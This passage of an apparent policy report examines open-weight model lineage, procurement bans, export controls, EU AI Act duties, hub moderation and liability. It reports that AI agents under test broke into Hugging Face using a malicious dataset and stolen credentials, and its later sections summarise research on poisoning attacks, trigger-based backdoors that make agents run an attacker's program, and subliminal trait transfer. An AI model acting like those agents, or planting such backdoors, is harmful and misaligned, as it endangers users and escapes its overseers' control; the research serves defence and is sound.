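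| Documented starting point | Qwen share of similar models, Cisco | Qwen share of similar models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the other models in the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

On average, the models derived from Qwen still resemble Qwen after NVIDIA's further training. The figures in the middle row are harder to explain. VAIL's tool finds more resemblance to Qwen than chance would produce, while Cisco's does not. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could affect a model's behaviour without making its weights similar, but Chang and colleagues cannot rule out that differences between the catalogues explain the result. In VAIL's catalogue, the share for individual models ranges from 0 to 54% among those derived from Qwen and from 1 to 38% among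 NVIDIA's own, so a buyer could not classify an individual model this way.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of the models in Cisco's catalogue, would be hard for a procurement officer to classify by developer or country, because NVIDIA made it from a model that DeepSeek had made from Qwen.

| Measure | What it excludes | Would it exclude AceReason-Nemotron-7B? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6604 | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Probably not |
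| Section 1532, mandatory part | AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer or related companies | Unclear, since both DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained the weights |
| Section 1532, optional part | AI from other companies that the Secretary considers a risk | Unclear, for the same reason |
| GSA draft | Foreign AI systems and components | Yes, if a parent model is a component |

Supporters of exclusion can reply that NVIDIA is answerable to American courts and has its own reputation to protect. That is a reasonable answer to worries about contracts, liability or access to data, but a poor one to the risk of a backdoor, because NVIDIA has no reliable way to find one in someone else's weights either. A buyer worried about backdoors therefore also has to exclude models descended from the excluded ones, which requires lineage records that are often missing.

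Excluding models by developer or country can also rule out too much. Chang and colleagues point out that if a firm runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the developer receives no data and cannot change or withdraw the model. They don't recommend for or against particular restrictions, but they say a rule about data access should depend on who hosts and updates the model, and a rule about inherited faults should depend on ancestry and tests. The developer's country still matters for sanctions and for which courts have jurisdiction.

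South Korea seems to have judged models by their ancestry. The National Law Review reports that the government dropped Naver, a Korean company, from its national model programme, reportedly because it relied on pretrained components that were not independent. Other governments have accepted models with foreign ancestry. K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION are both based on Qwen.

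### Is Qwen behind 40% of new derived models?

The disruption from banning Qwen's descendants depends on how many there are. The National Law Review says Qwen is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, but does not explain what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face's own figures allow a rough check. The hub gained roughly 4,000 models a day between August 2025 and February 2026, so the 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives that appeared each day in 2026 would be about 5% of all new models.

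This does not disprove the claim, because many uploads are not derived models and many uploaders leave the parent field empty. For 40% to be right, the hub would have to gain only about 500 recognised derivatives a day, one in eight of its new models. That is possible if the count includes only language models with a declared parent, and Alibaba's higher count of derivatives would make 40% easier to reach. The figure is therefore plausible for a narrow category but wrong as a share of all new models on the hub. Even by the lower count, Qwen has far too many derivatives to identify by hand.

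### Limits on supply from China

Buyers may also lose access because of decisions in Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The draft would require developers to get a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the largest Chinese training runs so far used about a fifth of the computing threshold, while four models exceed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The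 top-ten condition is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and mentions measures as different as safety and the number of calls a model receives.

Training data can also trigger the controls. China would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the legal category for the state's most sensitive information, and require a licence for models trained on "important data". According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model could be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several other conditions. Chinese developers would therefore need a fairly exact record of their training data, though the rule would not require them to show it to foreign buyers.

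The draft is much less strict on open-weight models than on secret ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The commerce ministry promised journalists nearly immediate automatic licences for new open-source releases, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, but a developer would need a licence to install one on servers abroad.

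This is the opposite of what a security-minded buyer would want. Beijing would not control hosted models, which send the buyer's data to a Chinese provider, but a copy on the buyer's own servers might in future depend on a Chinese licence.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) reports that the controls were still only a proposal on 3 December 2026, although the consultation had ended on 15 November. One part has applied since October, requiring developers to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. So registration has not stopped open releases, but Alibaba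 then released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson connect this with the government's concerns about cyberattacks, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons.

American models can become unavailable just as suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreigner could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but when the National Law Review described the episode, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. A European or Indian firm that chooses suppliers by country therefore has to consider the risk of losing access as well as sabotage. Downloading a model's weights protects the firm from a sudden cut-off, whichever country the model comes from, but the firm may still not get the next version.

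## The case for duties on model hubs, modifiers and buyers

A ban on one developer does nothing about the thousands of others who upload models, many of them anonymous or in countries where the regulator has no power. Some regulators and legal scholars accept that nobody can supervise every developer, so they want to put duties on the hubs that host models, the companies that modify them and the organisations that buy them. A hub or a large buyer has an address, staff and money, so courts can reach it much more easily than they can reach an anonymous uploader.

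This approach works only if most models pass through a few organisations. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract the ties between AI organisations from over 13,000 public documents, such as press releases and news articles. Among 1,204 companies with model-related ties, the best-connected tenth held about 85% of those ties. The researchers counted reported ties rather than sales, and they began their search with 36 well-known model developers, which favours prominent companies. They think a count by revenue would probably show even more concentration. Download figures are more direct evidence. Three repackaging organisations accounted for over 22% of downloads.

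### Responsibility among many contributors

When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the problem is worse for AI because the contributors now belong to different organisations. Each depends on what the others do, but may know little about companies even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". They also describe how large providers arrange these chains to keep commercial control while reducing their own legal risk, but they offer no concrete remedy.

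*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Suppose the appliance firm's assistant gives dangerous advice because the small company's fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. The large developer supplied the model but could not have prevented this. The small company caused the fault and could have found it by repeating the developer's safety tests. The hub could have asked the small company whether it had done so. The appliance firm could have tested the assistant before letting customers use it.

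This is a fair way to divide blame, but a court can do it only after something has gone wrong. A small company wants to know its duties before it publishes a model, and a numerical threshold gives it that certainty.

### The one-third threshold for modifiers

The European Commission set such a threshold in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes a modification is significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and adds that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

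Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which puts the threshold for modifying it at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens takes

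6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 50,000 times less than the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, only the tokens matter. A modifier would have to train the model on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

| Change to the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | No training | 0% |
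| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| Continued pretraining on 80 billion tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.6% |
| Continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 20% |
| Continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

If the modifier does not know the original computation and cannot estimate it, the threshold is, according to Freshfields, a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the AI Act's most strictly regulated class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fixed figures as the general rule, but the Commission's FAQ supports Freshfields. Under the fixed figure, a modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model would become a provider at about 80 billion tokens instead of five trillion. Few modifiers should need the fixed figures, since most developers of open-weight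 models publish the number of parameters and the size of the training data.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, but it also needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, so the original developer can fine-tune its own model as much as it likes without creating a new one.

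Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, and merging two models takes none. It is unclear whether the Commission could treat someone who makes such a change as a provider even though they fall below the compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission judges significant changes case by case and that the threshold is only a presumption, but in the FAQ it reads more like a fixed limit. A series of small changes by different companies also seems to avoid triggering provider duties, however much the model changes in total.

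The Commission chose a high threshold to protect innovation, and most hobbyists who fine-tune models would probably stop publishing if they had the full duties of a provider. But protecting innovation is a weak reason to reject a much smaller duty, such as a short statement of which model the modifier started from, what data it added and which safety tests it repeated. The modifier already knows all this, and a quantizer would have even less to report, mainly its settings and the hash of the parent file. A regulator could spare hobbyists by applying the duty only to modifiers that sell their models or reach a certain number of downloads.

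### Exemptions for open-source models

The AI Act also exempts many open-source developers from part of a provider's duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Commission does not accept licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. A developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information package for companies that build on the model. Qualifying developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

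An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example is below this threshold, but would be just above it if its developer had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

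A separate exemption covers finished open-source AI systems, unless they fall under the Act's rules on high-risk uses, prohibited practices or transparency, so an open-source customer-service assistant must still make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

The information package is probably the most useful document a base-model developer could give the appliance firm's supplier, and the exemption removes the duty to write it. Developers who give their models away can answer that they have no sales revenue to pay for the paperwork, and that anyone can examine the published weights. The first argument is persuasive for a university but less so for Alibaba, which also sells cloud services. The second is only partly true, because the weights don't show in readable form how the model was trained.

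### How Hugging Face checks and removes models

Hugging Face had no content policy covering models when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. He had fine-tuned an open model on over 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for hate speech. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Staff later blocked all access because they could not find a licence or access rule that would restrict the model to research.

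The company then developed its rules, which by mid-2023 prohibited malware, harassment and sexual content made without consent, among other things, in both models and users' comments. Moderators were to consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and suspicious code. The code scan is important for files in the older pickle format, which can run commands on a user's machine when they load the model. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them. But a file scan cannot show that a model is safe to use, because a backdoor in the weights also consists only of numbers.

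The hub offers gating for models that are risky but have legitimate uses. Users must accept the uploader's terms and share their contact details before downloading a gated model. Gorwa and Veale suggest this may be mere "friction theatre", because hubs did not verify the details at the time of their paper. Meta used a stricter version for Llama 2, allowing downloads only by people on its own list of email addresses.

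Removals can be controversial. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face took down satirical models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing the informal licence of the software behind them, and apparently never discussed the decision in public. They doubt that a hub should enforce whatever licence terms an uploader invents, because governments and companies can use vague terms to have legitimate models removed.

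Hugging Face adopted most of these practices voluntarily. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while Hugging Face claims 18 million developers worldwide. Gorwa and Veale found that under the AI Act, a hub is neither a developer nor a user of the models it hosts. A hub might count as a distributor, but that would conflict with the rule that a platform is liable for illegal uploads only once it knows about them. Regulators can still order hubs to remove a product under general EU market surveillance rules.

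### Required metadata, verified publishers and warnings

A law could go further and require hubs to collect information about every model's ancestry. Before a hub published a derived model, the uploader would have to fill in the parent field, which is now optional, and state the type of modification and any added data. Hubs could also verify that an account belongs to the organisation it names, which would protect users from impostors but would not show that the organisation's models are any good.

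With these records, a hub could pass on warnings. If IBM found a fault in the version of Granite with 146 derivatives in its family tree, it could post one notice, and the hub would display it on every derivative's page and email users who had asked for alerts. The appliance firm would then learn of a fault in a model two steps up the chain without having to check IBM's notices. Further training might have removed the fault from some derivatives, so the notice should say only that a model may be affected.

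The main practical objection is the time that checks would take. If a reviewer needed one working day to check each model's records (an invented figure), checking Hugging Face's roughly three million models would take about 13,600 person-years. But checking only the 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads up to August 2025 would take about 13 person-years. A hub could have software reject uploads with missing fields and have people check only the popular models.

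Gorwa and Veale also argue that hubs cannot analyse every model for every harm, and that outsiders should do some of the work. They propose "evidence packs", standard forms that list what anyone reporting a model must submit, such as the tests they ran or proof of misuse elsewhere. This would help hubs act on serious complaints without repeating a scientific study each time.

A stricter hub may also lose uploaders to other hubs. In 2023 someone put Meta's first Llama model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent while Meta was still restricting it to researchers. Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer service designed so that nobody could remove a model from it, opened the same year. When Civitai, a hub for image generators, tightened its rules, one user reported spending an hour downloading models of celebrities before the models disappeared.

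These examples are good evidence that hub rules cannot stop people determined to misuse a model, but they are weaker evidence against rules about records. The appliance firm doesn't want to evade a metadata requirement and would gain nothing by getting its model from BitTorrent. A company that wants customers like this firm therefore has a reason to stay on a hub they trust, as long as the forms don't become too burdensome.

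### NVIDIA's purchase and the July breach

Duties on hubs would also give more power to whoever owns the largest one. NVIDIA has agreed to pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion to retain its staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal*. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. NVIDIA is already the hub's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500 releases, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Acquires Hugging Face for US$12.93B Post-Breach* (2026). It would own the company that decides which of its competitors' models to verify, restrict or remove.

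NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to everyone and that developers won't have to use NVIDIA's chips. This addresses the fear of being tied to NVIDIA's hardware, but not of biased moderation. A law that gave hubs new duties could also require them to publish their moderation criteria, give reasons for each removal and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Gorwa and Veale also think that successful moderation will need independent structures for appeals and oversight, which will need funding.

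A hub that holds most of the world's open-weight models is also an attractive target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, and continued with stolen credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its own published software packages were clean.

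Investing News Network's account, written after further investigations, says that the agents copied private test data into a public dataset but mentions no altered models. So there is no sign that anyone downloaded an altered model. But it would be hard to prove that none of three million models had been altered unless their makers had signed the files or kept hashes elsewhere. This is an argument for making signatures part of a hub's duties, especially for popular models.

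### Purchasing conditions

Buyers can ask for evidence without waiting for a new law. The appliance firm's contract with the small company could require the name and hash of the parent model, a description of the added data, and test results for the exact version the firm receives. The small company could also promise to report any serious fault it learns about in the next three years. Unlike GSA's draft clause on American AI, these conditions would not exclude a well-documented model because of its country of origin.

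Most small firms have little power to insist on such terms. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers use standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, and someone who downloads a free model often has no contract beyond a licence that disclaims all responsibility. A government or a large bank has more bargaining power. If it requires test results for a popular model, the supplier must produce them once and can then share them with everyone. However, only large suppliers may be able to afford to meet the conditions. A public buyer can reduce this risk by asking for less when the application is harmless and by accepting tests that someone else has already paid for.

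### Product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act

Liability law gives companies a financial reason to ask for such evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that a defect caused their injury or damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses.

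If the assistant told a customer to open a gas valve and her kitchen burned down, she could probably claim compensation from the appliance firm, even if the fault came from the base model. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that uses such software in a commercial product is liable for its defects. The firm could try to recover the money from the small company, but would have little hope of getting it from a volunteer who quantized the model for free.

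There is a case for making the firm pay even for a fault it could not see, because it chose the model, earns money from it and decides what the assistant may talk about, while the customer had no influence on any of this. But liability favours large companies that can survive an expensive claim.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must check the components they use, including open-source ones, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. The assistant on the firm's website is probably not covered on its own, but it would be if the firm built it into a washing machine.

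The act also requires a software bill of materials, but only for top-level components. The firm could therefore list the quantized model and leave out everything it descends from. Merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as selling it, so the act adds little to a hub's duties. The act is also better suited to ordinary security holes than to faults a model has learned, which are much harder to repair.

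### Insurance and shared base models

Insurance could help small firms bear these risks, and insurers could demand evidence that a single customer cannot. But when many customers depend on the same base model, an insurer may face claims from all of them at once. For example, an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI fault that costs €100,000, expects to pay €1 million a year. If the faults are independent, it will almost never pay more than €2 million in a year. If all the customers use the same base model and any fault affects all of them at once, the average is still €1 million a year, but about once a century the insurer has to pay €100 million.

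An insurer therefore has good reason to ask which base model each customer's application is built on, and to charge more or refuse cover when too many share one. It can also avoid the problem by not insuring AI. Since January 2026, Verisk's standard policy wordings for American insurers have included optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Governments could make insurance compulsory for risky uses, as they do for cars. Insurers would then have to find out more about the models they cover, though their first premiums would be largely guesswork because they would have few past claims to go on.

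## Whether faults in a base model survive into applications

Training-data summaries, lineage records and insurers' questions about shared base models are based on the assumption that a fault in a base model reaches the applications built on it. If later training removed most faults, a deployer would have much less reason to ask about its base model's data. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving models a known fault, training them further in the usual ways and measuring how much of the fault remained. What a model learns in pretraining often lasts, although some planted behaviours fade or disappear. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are much less durable.

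### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Anyone can post poisoned documents on the web, and a developer may collect them for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share to plant a backdoor, which would have made the largest models the hardest to attack.

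Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had over 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text, and the models showed a rise of over 200.

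The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The training set for a 13-billion-parameter model had 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. Earlier experiments had typically assumed 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have been 260 million tokens, over 600 times as many as the attack needed.

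Fine-tuning data is vulnerable in the same way. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Developers who fine-tune a model therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute a few bad examples.

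Souly and colleagues note that they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it in a base model without further training. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data, and they could not explain the pattern. Their main result therefore applies to base models, but most people use post-trained models.

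### Following a backdoor through post-training

An earlier experiment covered part of that gap. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

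Three of the four attacks tested had a measurable effect after both stages. One made the model write gibberish, and another made it repeat its confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or state false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist, though its trigger still made the largest model's answers incoherent.

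The gibberish attack survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. That is a million tokens, about 2.4 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different documents and training sets, but it suggests that the simplest kind of backdoor can survive post-training with hundreds of documents rather than millions. The third attack is more relevant to the appliance firm from the earlier example, because an assistant that always recommends one brand of washing machine would be a commercial problem. But this bias needs no trigger, so the firm could find it by asking the assistant to compare brands.

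Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. It made the agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poisoned. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, they added a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software checks whether it has solved them. All the post-training data was clean.

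The team compared two kinds of trigger. The first was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, such as a file path containing a particular company's name. The second was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The last column of the table gives the success rate for a single attempt. All figures are averages over three training runs.

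| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
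| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor survived all three stages and worked better in larger models. Hu and colleagues explain that the rates in the "after pretraining" column are low because a base model has not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and that the backdoor appears only once supervised fine-tuning has taught that format. A low rate after pretraining therefore doesn't mean that the fault is absent. Someone who vetted the 4-billion-parameter base model with the rare string would have seen the malicious command on 0.4% of prompts, compared with 10.5% in the finished agent.

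Many of the success rates are low, and they depend heavily on the conditions. When the poisoned documents were written in a less effective way, the rates for the largest finished agent fell to 3.2% for ordinary text and almost zero for the rare string. Rates also varied between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary text.

The rare-string backdoor was also uneven across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of triggering it at each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²), but the measured rate was 10.5%. So the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

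The number of poisoned documents matters too. In a single training run with the rare string, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and the finished agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Their highest success rate, 92.7%, came at a share of 0.1%, which would be about 500,000 documents of the same length. That is around 2,000 times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to make base models write gibberish, so the two results together do not show that 250 documents can take over nine out of ten agents. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary-text trigger at the lower shares, so it might work with far fewer documents.

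Ordinary quality tests would not reveal such a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained without poison never did. The damage also depends on what the application can do. An assistant that only answers questions cannot run the attacker's program, which is another reason to restrict permissions tightly, as security engineers recommend.

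### Why some backdoors disappear

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, in all three model sizes compared. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for a success rate above 90% before the preference training.

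In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, preference training changed almost nothing, although both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of safety examples. The likely reason is that this data trains a model in how to respond to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the first backdoor changed, but has little to do with running commands on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the only attack that did not survive their post-training was the one aimed at harmful requests.

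If this is right, clean training tends to remove a backdoor when the training covers the behaviour the backdoor affects. Fine-tuning a model on delivery enquiries would then probably leave most backdoors intact. But this explanation rests on three quite different experiments, and there is at least one exception. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that safety training on clean data may fail to overwrite a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues report that, in the same study, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

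### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a fault from another model's output, even if the text has nothing to do with the fault. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), they instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. A model they trained to behave badly in general also passed this on through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

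Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

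Preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the control, and preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two to three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The researchers then used the dolphin-preferring model to paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

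A content filter misses this because it examines the meaning of each text. A sentence can be paraphrased correctly in many ways, and the teacher's preference for dolphins seems to make it choose some wordings slightly more often. Suppose a neutral model uses one of two equally good wordings 50% of the time, and the dolphin-loving teacher uses it 52% of the time (invented figures). No single sentence is suspicious, but over 10,000 sentences the difference adds up to about 200 extra uses, four times the standard deviation expected from chance, and a model can learn such patterns in training. An auditor could find the pattern with statistics, but only by knowing which wordings to count and how often an unbiased model uses them.

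In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the signal has any meaning. A model that prefers cats might, for instance, write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, random noise in the model's weights should weaken the effect. They added noise to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same altered copy of each as teacher and student. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental features of the weights carry much of the signal, and a person reading the data could not recognise them.

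Such accidental features can guide the student only if it has them too. Cloud and colleagues therefore argued that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, and they found no transfer between models that started from different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without the same starting weights. They repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparable student trained on neutral numbers, and measured how much the preference had shifted in those cases.

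| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median shift in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
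| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually much weaker. The table probably exaggerates how much transfer would happen by accident, because the researchers tried many training settings and the medians leave out runs in which the student failed to beat the controls. Longer training tended to strengthen the effect but damaged the student's general command of language.

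The model behind the supplier's training examples therefore matters to the appliance firm. If the supplier wrote its customer-service replies with an altered version of the same base model, the replies could pass on an unwanted trait without showing any sign of it. If it used a model from another family, the risk is probably lower. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that produced it, since filtering the text is not enough. Their results on preferences for dolphins are limited evidence, though, because they tested only one small model, and they say it remains open whether traits that matter for safety spread through natural language in the same way.

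### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

A deployer would like later training to remove faults such as backdoors and subliminal traits but keep the model's refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals. Some of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used closed providers' fine-tuning services, so this can also happen when a firm fine-tunes a rented model.

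In *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed recent test of a related safeguard, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to stop models from answering questions about biology relevant to weapons. Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The safeguard quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject. They had not tried to remove the safeguard, and the articles contained no instructions to ignore it.

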